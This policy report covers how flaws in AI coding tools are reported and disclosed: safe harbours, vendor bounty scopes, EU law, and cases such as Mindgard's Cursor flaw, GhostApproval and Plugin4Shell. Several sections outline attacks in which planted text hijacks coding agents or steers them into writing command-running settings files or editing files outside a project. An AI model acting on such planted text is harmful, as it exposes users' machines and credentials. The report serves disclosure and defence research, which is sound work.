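FLARE-AI, the reporting system that Longpre and colleagues built, accepts reports of any flaw, whether or not it involves an attacker or has already caused harm. Its form has six required fields, and the reporter can send the completed report to many developers, agencies and incident databases at once. The 12 existing systems they surveyed required between four and about 20 fields, and only three allowed anonymous reports. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a related arrangement in which a coordination centre tags each report by model, and companies subscribe to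 the tags relevant to them.

The obvious objection is that vendors would get more worthless reports than they could handle. Anyone can get a model to write a wrong program, and a form that reaches dozens of organisations can send them all the same useless complaint. Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more useful reports or faster fixes.

Cattell and colleagues offer a partial answer: judge ordinary mistakes collectively and statistically. A vendor could ask for failure counts and the result on an unaltered input, except where a single failure is severe enough to report on its own. This requirement would add little work for a serious researcher and would exclude most reports that consist of a single screenshot.

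### The case for a safe harbour

Testing a model can break its vendor's rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) notes that the terms of service of popular AI systems forbid much of this research, including jailbreaks, even when it is meant to make the system safer. A vendor can respond by closing the researcher's account or suing. The paper reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney have suspended accounts during public-interest research, but it omits most details to protect the people involved.

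In the United States, a company might sue a researcher under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which covers unauthorised access to computers, or the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which covers bypassing technical protections. It is unclear how these laws apply to attacks on models, and that alone may deter researchers.

The paper proposes that vendors make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, the vendor promises not to sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, the vendor promises to try not to penalise these researchers' accounts and to offer an appeal if it does. In return, researchers must promptly report what they find, avoid harming users, leave other people's data alone and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

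Critics may worry that attackers will pose as researchers. The paper's reply is that protection depends on what a person did, judged afterwards, so someone who stole data would not be protected even if they called themselves a researcher. This is a good reply for lawsuits but a weaker one for account suspensions, because a vendor may have to decide whether to block an account while a possible attack is under way.

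Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues suggest that universities and non-profit organisations vet researchers and take responsibility for any misuse of their access. That could leave out independent researchers, who find many software vulnerabilities. Alternatively, the paper suggests a transparent appeals process for suspended researchers. Anyone could use it, but the suspension would still interrupt their work.

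No one knows how much research these fears prevent. The evidence comes from informal discussions among the paper's authors and their colleagues, and they acknowledge that it misses people who gave up or never started. Vendors don't need a precise answer before offering a safe harbour, because offering one requires little of them.

A vendor can promise to waive its own claims against researchers, but it can't stop a criminal prosecution. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. That is a policy rather than a law, and testing a model for harmful answers may not count as security research.

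In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs reporting programmes for other companies, introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), companies that adopt it promise to refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service and support researchers if a third party makes a claim. The safe harbour covers only systems the company owns or controls. Many coding tools run another company's model, so a researcher may need the same promise from both companies.

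### The rules for coding tools in 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and GitHub all accept some reports about their coding tools, but none simply pays for any bad code a model writes:

| Vendor | What can earn a reward | What normally can't |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Copilot's agent reaching data outside its assigned repository, or acting without a required confirmation or review | Insecure code suggestions, or prompt injection with no further security effect |
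| OpenAI | Planted text that hijacks a user's agent at least half the time, or other agent actions with plausible and material harm | Jailbreaks |
| Anthropic | Security vulnerabilities in its products, including Claude Code | Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations |
| Google | Attacks on AI products that change a victim's data or leak it | Content violations, which go to other channels |

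GitHub's bug bounty doesn't cover the security of Copilot's suggestions, although GitHub provides an email address for reporting insecure patterns. INSEC's comments and XOXO's renamed variables both work by making the model suggest insecure code, so neither attack would normally earn a reward. Hidden text in a bug report that makes Copilot's agent propose insecure code doesn't qualify either, because a person is supposed to review the code, but it does qualify if the code reaches a protected branch without the required review.

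This division makes sense for GitHub's engineers, who can fix a broken review requirement but can't guarantee good code. It is less reassuring for users, because a reviewer might well approve XOXO's normal-looking programs.

OpenAI (2026) opened a separate bounty for safety problems in March. It covers agents including Codex and pays up to $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. To qualify, a hijacking must work at least half the time. This rule makes reports easier to check, but it is a poor measure of danger because an attacker can keep repeating an attack that usually fails. The category for other harmful actions doesn't mention an attacker, so an agent that deletes a user's files by mistake might qualify.

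OpenAI pays for jailbreaks only in special campaigns. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would get the model to answer five biological safety questions. It accepted attempts only in Codex Desktop, a coding product, although the test was unrelated to code.

In its public rules, as of May 2026, Anthropic still welcomes reports of ways to bypass the permission prompt that Claude Code shows before running a command. It warns that it will probably close many of them as duplicates because it is already working on a broader fix. Anthropic considers users responsible if they let Claude Code edit files automatically and other software then runs those files. A separate programme covers model safety, but participants must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement, which could be a problem for anyone who wants to publish.

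Google puts its coding agent Jules in the middle of three product tiers in its AI bug bounty program, SecurityWeek reported. The top reward is $20,000, for flagship products such as Search and Gemini, and bonuses can raise it to $30,000, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* explain that it treats abuse differently from security bugs because bugs need to be fixed, whereas the risk of abuse often comes with a useful feature that Google wants to keep.

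Legal protection for researchers still depends partly on the vendor's discretion. GitHub promises not to take civil or criminal action over good-faith research, treats it as authorised under the CFAA and waives DMCA claims, but it can't make the same promise for third parties. Anthropic also promises not to sue. Both companies reserve the right to decide who acted in good faith, a practice Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues wanted to end. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of their paper, though they found the wording ambiguous. Their account of Google is inconsistent. They write that it had a safe harbour, but their comparison of Gemini's policies shows none.

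Anthropic asks researchers not to reveal a vulnerability until it has given written confirmation. Its own rules set no deadline for this confirmation, although they also refer to HackerOne's disclosure guidelines. A researcher who plans to submit to a conference would benefit from agreeing on a disclosure date at the start.

### What the law requires of vendors

Most of these arrangements are voluntary, but European law adds some duties. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, requires makers of software and connected devices to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting in their products, starting on 11 September 2026. For an exploited vulnerability, the maker must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation, give more detail within 72 hours, and send a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes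 available.

The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and doesn't require the weakness to be in conventional code. Prompt injection against an installed coding agent could plausibly count as an exploited vulnerability once criminals start using it. Neither a researcher's demonstration nor an accidental deletion triggers the 24-hour deadline, because neither involves malicious use of a weakness. It is less clear how far the Act covers a model that runs only on a vendor's servers.

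Cattell and colleagues note that the Act also requires software manufacturers to adopt coordinated disclosure. Under the original timetable, that duty begins in December 2027, so it doesn't yet help a researcher whose report goes unanswered.

The EU's AI Act deals more directly with how AI systems behave, but its reporting rules cover serious incidents rather than flaws. Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, which don't normally include coding assistants. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but only grave outcomes count, such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property. An agent that destroyed a hospital's records might meet this standard, while a model that often writes insecure login pages would not until serious harm occurred. Neither Act requires a vendor to pay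 for a report or to treat insecure suggestions as a vulnerability.

### Reports written by AI

Language models have also made it much easier to produce vulnerability reports. In July 2026, GitHub (2026) described a growing queue of reports and announced a permanent invitation-only tier for researchers with a good record. Reports in the public programme now earn less, with a critical finding paying a fixed $10,000, down from $20,000 to $30,000 or more, while invited researchers can still earn at least $30,000 (The Hacker News, *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier*, 2026).

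This makes careless reports less profitable, but it also penalises a newcomer whose first finding is excellent. Requiring proof targets careless reports more precisely. GitHub allows researchers to use AI but holds them responsible for checking what it produces. Anthropic may close AI-written reports that are only theoretical.

Accurate reports can also overwhelm the people who receive them. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, an April 2026 post to the public open-source security mailing list oss-security, Stanley (2026) wrote that his projects faced a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from people using language models. He wondered whether embargoes still made sense. If one person found a vulnerability with a model, others could probably do the same, and details in users' prompts might reach other people through AI services.

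Dahlman (2026) replied that training a large model takes much longer than the list's 14-day limit on embargoes, so leaks through training shouldn't be the main concern. He also distinguished between a flaw found with a small model on a home computer and one that cost tens of thousands of dollars to find. Attackers are likely to find the first soon, but keeping the second secret may still allow useful time for a fix. He added that ending embargoes wouldn't reduce the work, because maintainers would have to write the same fixes with more interruptions and less time.

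Dahlman's distinction would make a better rule than Stanley's proposal to give up embargoes for everything found with a language model. It would be awkward to apply to attacks on the models, though, because other people could soon rediscover attack strings as cheap to find as INSEC's, while a lasting fix might require retraining. An embargo long enough for retraining would also give attackers time to find the strings themselves.

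AI may help maintainers work through the queue of reports it created. Walton (2026) relayed Anthropic's suggestion that maintainers use models to remove duplicates, assess severity and draft fixes, but warned that they need thorough tests before they can trust the results. Reports about a model's behaviour suit this kind of automation well. A vendor could run the reported input and an unaltered version 100 times each in a sandbox, to give an engineer two failure rates to start from instead of a screenshot.

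## What happened when flaws in AI coding tools were reported

Many flaws in AI coding tools are ordinary software defects that don't involve the model. For example, an editor might run a program it should have ignored, or install a different version of a plugin from the one it lists. Coordinated disclosure suits these defects better than flaws in which planted text misleads the model, but one of the most bitter disputes of 2026 was about an ordinary defect with a well-known fix.

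### Mindgard's report to Cursor

The code editor Cursor reportedly has more than a million daily users. Like most editors, it runs Git, the program developers use to track versions of their code, in the background. On Windows, it looked for Git in several places, including the folder the developer had just opened. If that folder contained a malicious program with Git's name, Cursor ran it without asking. Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* describes a harmless demonstration in which the Windows calculator kept opening new windows while the project was open. The attack didn't involve prompt injection or the model.

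Mindgard, a company that sells security testing for AI systems, found the flaw on 15 December 2025 and emailed Cursor's published security address the same day. It received no answer to that email or to a follow-up three days later. On 13 January, Mindgard asked on LinkedIn for a contact at Cursor. Two days later, Cursor's security chief explained that an automated invitation to the company's private bug bounty had failed, and sent one by hand. Mindgard submitted the report again through HackerOne, where it was closed as out of scope the next day. Mindgard objected, HackerOne reproduced the flaw and reopened the report, and on 20 January HackerOne confirmed that Cursor had the details.

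Mindgard asked for an update four times over the next ten weeks and heard nothing from Cursor. On 1 June, Mindgard told HackerOne that it intended to publish. It released the full details on 14 July, 211 days after its first email, while the flaw was still unpatched.

Publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers too, but users could act on this warning. Mindgard advised them to open unfamiliar projects only in a disposable virtual machine, and told administrators how to stop Windows from running such programs inside project folders. Holding back part of the explanation would have achieved little, because anyone who understood the flaw could exploit it, and administrators needed the program's name to block it.

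### Who should distrust the folder

Cursor first responded publicly when a spokesperson told the news site Dark Reading, "I can confirm we are addressing this", according to It's FOSS's *Cursor AI's Silence on a Critical Flaw Jeopardizes Millions of Users*. The company then defended its decision by citing a "shared responsibility model", according to The Stack's *Cursor says seven-month unresolved bug is not its responsibility*. Under this model, customers decide which repositories, prompts and tools to bring into the editor, and Cursor gives them controls to manage the risk. The spokesperson said problems that depend on malicious material already being there "generally fall outside our bug bounty scope".

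Cursor made the same argument in a post on its user forum, *Addressing the recent Mindgard report*, and added that the flaw affected only Windows users who opened a folder that already contained the malicious program. Customers who expected to handle such folders could switch on Workspace Trust, a setting that opens unfamiliar projects in a restricted mode. Cursor also admitted that it had not told Mindgard its decision promptly.

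Mindgard replied in *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?*, which accepts that vendors and customers share responsibility, but only where the software shows customers the decision they are supposed to make. Developers open strangers' projects every day to review a change or investigate a bug, and they expect to read the code without running it. Workspace Trust was off by default and disabled the AI features that people use Cursor for. Cursor also hadn't demonstrated that the setting blocked this attack.

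Mindgard has the better argument, because a user can't take responsibility for a decision that never appears on the screen. A developer who chooses to run a stranger's program does take a known risk, and no editor can make that program safe. The limits Cursor mentions reduce the number of likely victims, which made the fix less urgent but didn't change who should have written it.

The two companies were also partly arguing about different things. Mindgard says Cursor put the flaw outside its definition of a security issue. Cursor said in its forum statement only that the report was outside its bug bounty. The bounty determines who gets paid, and a company can fix a flaw without paying a reward for the report.

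In August 2026, Cursor added a note to its statement explaining that the editor now finds Git at a fixed location it has checked, and rejects any copy inside the open project. Cursor told users to install version 3.13.25 or later. This way of finding Git is the standard remedy, and Mindgard says the makers of several other developer tools had already adopted it, so Cursor could probably have made the change in January. The fix came within seven weeks of publication, after seven months of private reporting had failed to produce one. Cursor may already have been working on it, but the timing suggests that publicity helped.

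Cursor had handled similar reports better before. A flaw in its command-line tool let a malicious project run a command as soon as the victim opened it, and Cursor fixed it even though the victim had chosen the project. That flaw received a CVE identifier in November 2025, less than six weeks before Mindgard's first email, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64109* (2025). The security start-up Cyata reported another serious flaw, in the way Cursor installed connections to outside tools, and Cursor patched it within two days of its discovery, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cyata flags agentic AI supply-chain risk in Cursor remote code execution bug* (2025). Cursor lists such connections among the things customers choose for themselves, so the scope rule alone doesn't explain why Mindgard waited so long. The failed invitation and the unanswered messages were probably bigger reasons.

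### Approving the wrong file

Anthropic made a similar argument about responsibility in another case, but this time Cursor disagreed. The security company Wiz found that a malicious project could contain a link disguised as an ordinary settings file. When a developer asked an agent to set up the project, the agent followed the link and changed a sensitive file elsewhere on the computer. In several tools, the approval prompt showed only the link's harmless name. Wiz called the flaw GhostApproval and reported it in early 2026 to the makers of six coding assistants.

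*GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the six vendors' responses as of July. Amazon, Google and Cursor treated the flaw as a vulnerability and fixed it, and Cursor issued a CVE identifier. Augment and Windsurf acknowledged the report but did not follow up. Anthropic replied that the scenario was "outside our threat model" because a user who trusts a folder and approves an edit is responsible for that decision.

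Anthropic's position is easier to defend than Cursor's was in the Git case, because here the user made a decision. Someone who trusts a malicious project can also be harmed in many other ways, such as by running its code. But approving a change to one file isn't consent to change another, and a vendor that relies on the user's judgement should at least show the user the right file. Wiz proposed a modest fix in which the tool works out where the link leads before asking for approval, and warns the user if the edit would land outside the project.

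Cursor's decision to fix GhostApproval also makes its scope rule seem less strict. GhostApproval and the flaw Mindgard reported both required the victim to open a malicious project, and Wiz reported GhostApproval around the time Mindgard was trying to get an answer.

### Plugin4Shell

In the Plugin4Shell case, four vendors made the same mistake. Coding agents install plugins from online catalogues, which can pin a plugin to one exact snapshot to stop its owner from changing the code after review. Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the pinned snapshot but didn't check that they had received it. Whoever controlled the plugin's repository could therefore supply different code, and the agent would still report the approved version.

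The security start-up AIR found the flaw in May 2026, told all four vendors in June and published on 17 September. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages ten days later:

| Agent | Outcome | What users could learn from the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June | The release notes didn't mention the fix |
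| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0, which AIR checked on 12 August | The list of changes included the new check |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported | No relevant change listed |
| Gemini CLI | Google confirmed on 4 August that it would not patch it | Google was retiring the product for most users |

Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes the repair as a single line that compares the installed code with the pin and stops if they differ. Each vendor could add it without waiting for the others, but only two of the four had done so after about three months.

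Google had already ruled out a fix, so AIR could never have published if it had waited for every vendor to be ready. Publication exposed Copilot users to some extra risk, but companies also learned from it that they should check who controlled their plugins' repositories, which is the main protection available without a patch.

Anthropic's silence in June may have been sensible, because a release note about the new check could have revealed the flaw while the other three agents were still vulnerable. That reason no longer applied once AIR published. According to a report cited by Digital Matters, none of the vendors had issued a security advisory by 18 September, and the flaw had no CVE identifier. A company that relies on advisories to decide when to update could easily have kept using a vulnerable version.

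The danger was real but narrower than the headlines suggested, because an attacker first had to control the repository of a plugin that people already used, for instance by stealing its maintainer's account. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* explains that catalogues could block the main version of the attack by accepting only plugins from hosts that refuse a certain kind of name, which in practice means GitHub. That would exclude other hosts the agents officially support. The fault in Gemini CLI was slightly different, so this measure wouldn't protect its remaining users, who also had no patch.

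### When the model is misled

Attackers can use planted text to exploit an ordinary editor feature. In one attack, the text causes the agent to write a settings file, which makes the editor run a command the next time someone opens the project. The attack starts with the model's mistake, but because the editor runs the command, the vendor can make the editor ask for confirmation before acting on a settings file that an agent has changed.

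The largest set of reports about editor features and agents is IDEsaster, from 2025. The security researcher Ari Marzouk spent six months examining AI code editors and assistants and found more than 30 vulnerabilities in over ten products, including Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Every product Marzouk tested was vulnerable. BeyondMachines' *Researchers report a vulnerability class in AI-powered development tools dubbed IDEsaster* lists 24 CVE identifiers and security advisories from vendors including Amazon Web Services. The attacks used features of the underlying editor, some of which had presumably been safe when only a person could trigger them.

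For flaws that involve an AI agent, 24 CVE identifiers is a good result. This may be partly because the reports identified specific behavior in each product, so each vendor had something to change. However, the totals can count one weakness in ten products as ten vulnerabilities, and a flaw can have a CVE identifier even if the vendor hasn't fixed it.

Similar reports can also go badly. The security company Cymulate found ways to use planted text to run commands, through files that editors process automatically. It lists Cursor's command-line tool, AWS's Kiro, the Codex desktop app and Gemini CLI among the affected products. Cymulate writes in *When AI Tools Become the Backdoor* that one vendor engaged thoroughly, one paid a bounty but gave the fix a low priority, and the rest closed the reports without much technical discussion. It credits only GitHub with properly checking its report, and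 says some vendors told it that users were responsible.

This account gives only one side, and a vendor may have had good reasons to close a report. But the contrast with IDEsaster suggests that a model's involvement doesn't decide the outcome by itself. It does give vendors an extra reason to refuse a report, which some of them use.

The vendors' own projects were vulnerable, which weakens the idea that customers should manage these risks. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, researchers showed attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI ran them in their own GitHub repositories. The attacks could run code on machines the vendors managed and steal credentials, as eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reports. The vendors had chosen the settings themselves, knew the products better than anyone, and shipped similar defaults to customers. If they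 couldn't configure their agents safely, it is unreasonable to expect an ordinary development team to do so.

### Scope, ownership and deadlines

For Cursor's search for Git, the disguised links and the unverified plugins, a repair was available and at least one vendor made it. Technical difficulty therefore explains little of the delay. The state of each case on the day of publication shows how much the results varied:

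| Case | Reported privately | Published | State at publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyata's flaw in Cursor | 2025 | December 2025 | Fixed within two days of discovery |
| Mindgard's flaw in Cursor | 15 December 2025 | 14 July 2026 | Not fixed |
| GhostApproval | Early 2026 | July 2026 | Fixed by three of six vendors |
| Plugin4Shell | June 2026 | 17 September 2026 | Fixed by two of four vendors |

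Many of the problems with these reports came from disagreements about scope. If a bug bounty excludes anything that starts with a malicious project, the person sorting reports can close one in a day without assessing how serious it is. A better rule would cover harm unless it followed from a choice the tool clearly presented to the user. The Git flaw would then qualify, and so would GhostApproval wherever the prompt showed the wrong file. A developer who knowingly runs a stranger's program would still bear the risk.

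A flaw can go unfixed even when everyone agrees it is in scope, if nobody takes charge of the repair. HackerOne reproduced the Cursor flaw within a day of receiving Mindgard's report, but it couldn't change Cursor's code, and for months it mainly passed on messages. With Plugin4Shell, it was clear who was responsible for each product, because only the agent's developer could fully restore the check. That helped users of Claude Code and Codex, but not users of Gemini CLI, whose developer was abandoning it.

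A deadline lets the researcher publish even if the vendor doesn't answer. Mindgard's published timeline mentions no plan to go public before June. If it had announced the customary 90-day deadline in its first email, it would have published on 15 March, four months earlier than it did. If Cursor had then reacted to publicity in the same way, users would have had a fix by early May. Setting a deadline early also means the researcher doesn't have to decide, after months of silence, whether another reminder might work.

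But deadlines don't guarantee a patch. In late October 2026, researchers described flaws in the web browsers built into five AI coding tools. In two of them, VS Code and Codex, a single file could read everything on a developer's disk. Both were still unpatched, according to *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (Zorz, 2026).

### Researchers with something to sell

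Mindgard, Wiz, AIR, Cyata and Cymulate all sell security products or services. This affects how they present their work, though it doesn't make their findings wrong, and some of these flaws might have stayed hidden for longer without a commercial incentive. AIR notes in its post that Plugin4Shell did not affect customers of its own products. It also calls the flaw the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem, although it has just described its own earlier finding that 925 agent skills could be hijacked through the repositories behind them. Mindgard says in one paragraph that more than 197 versions of Cursor were released while it waited, and in another that more than 70 were.

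The published cases are also unrepresentative. A researcher whose report leads to a quick fix may publish a short note or nothing, while a seven-month wait is much more newsworthy. Some researchers also give up without publishing, so the record is missing failures as well as successes. These cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often vendors ignore reports or to rank the vendors.

The dates are more reliable than the superlatives because a vendor can easily contradict a wrong date. Public records confirm some of the outcomes, such as the new check listed in Codex's changelog. Cursor disputed that it was responsible for the Git flaw, but not that the flaw existed, and it admitted that it had been slow to answer.
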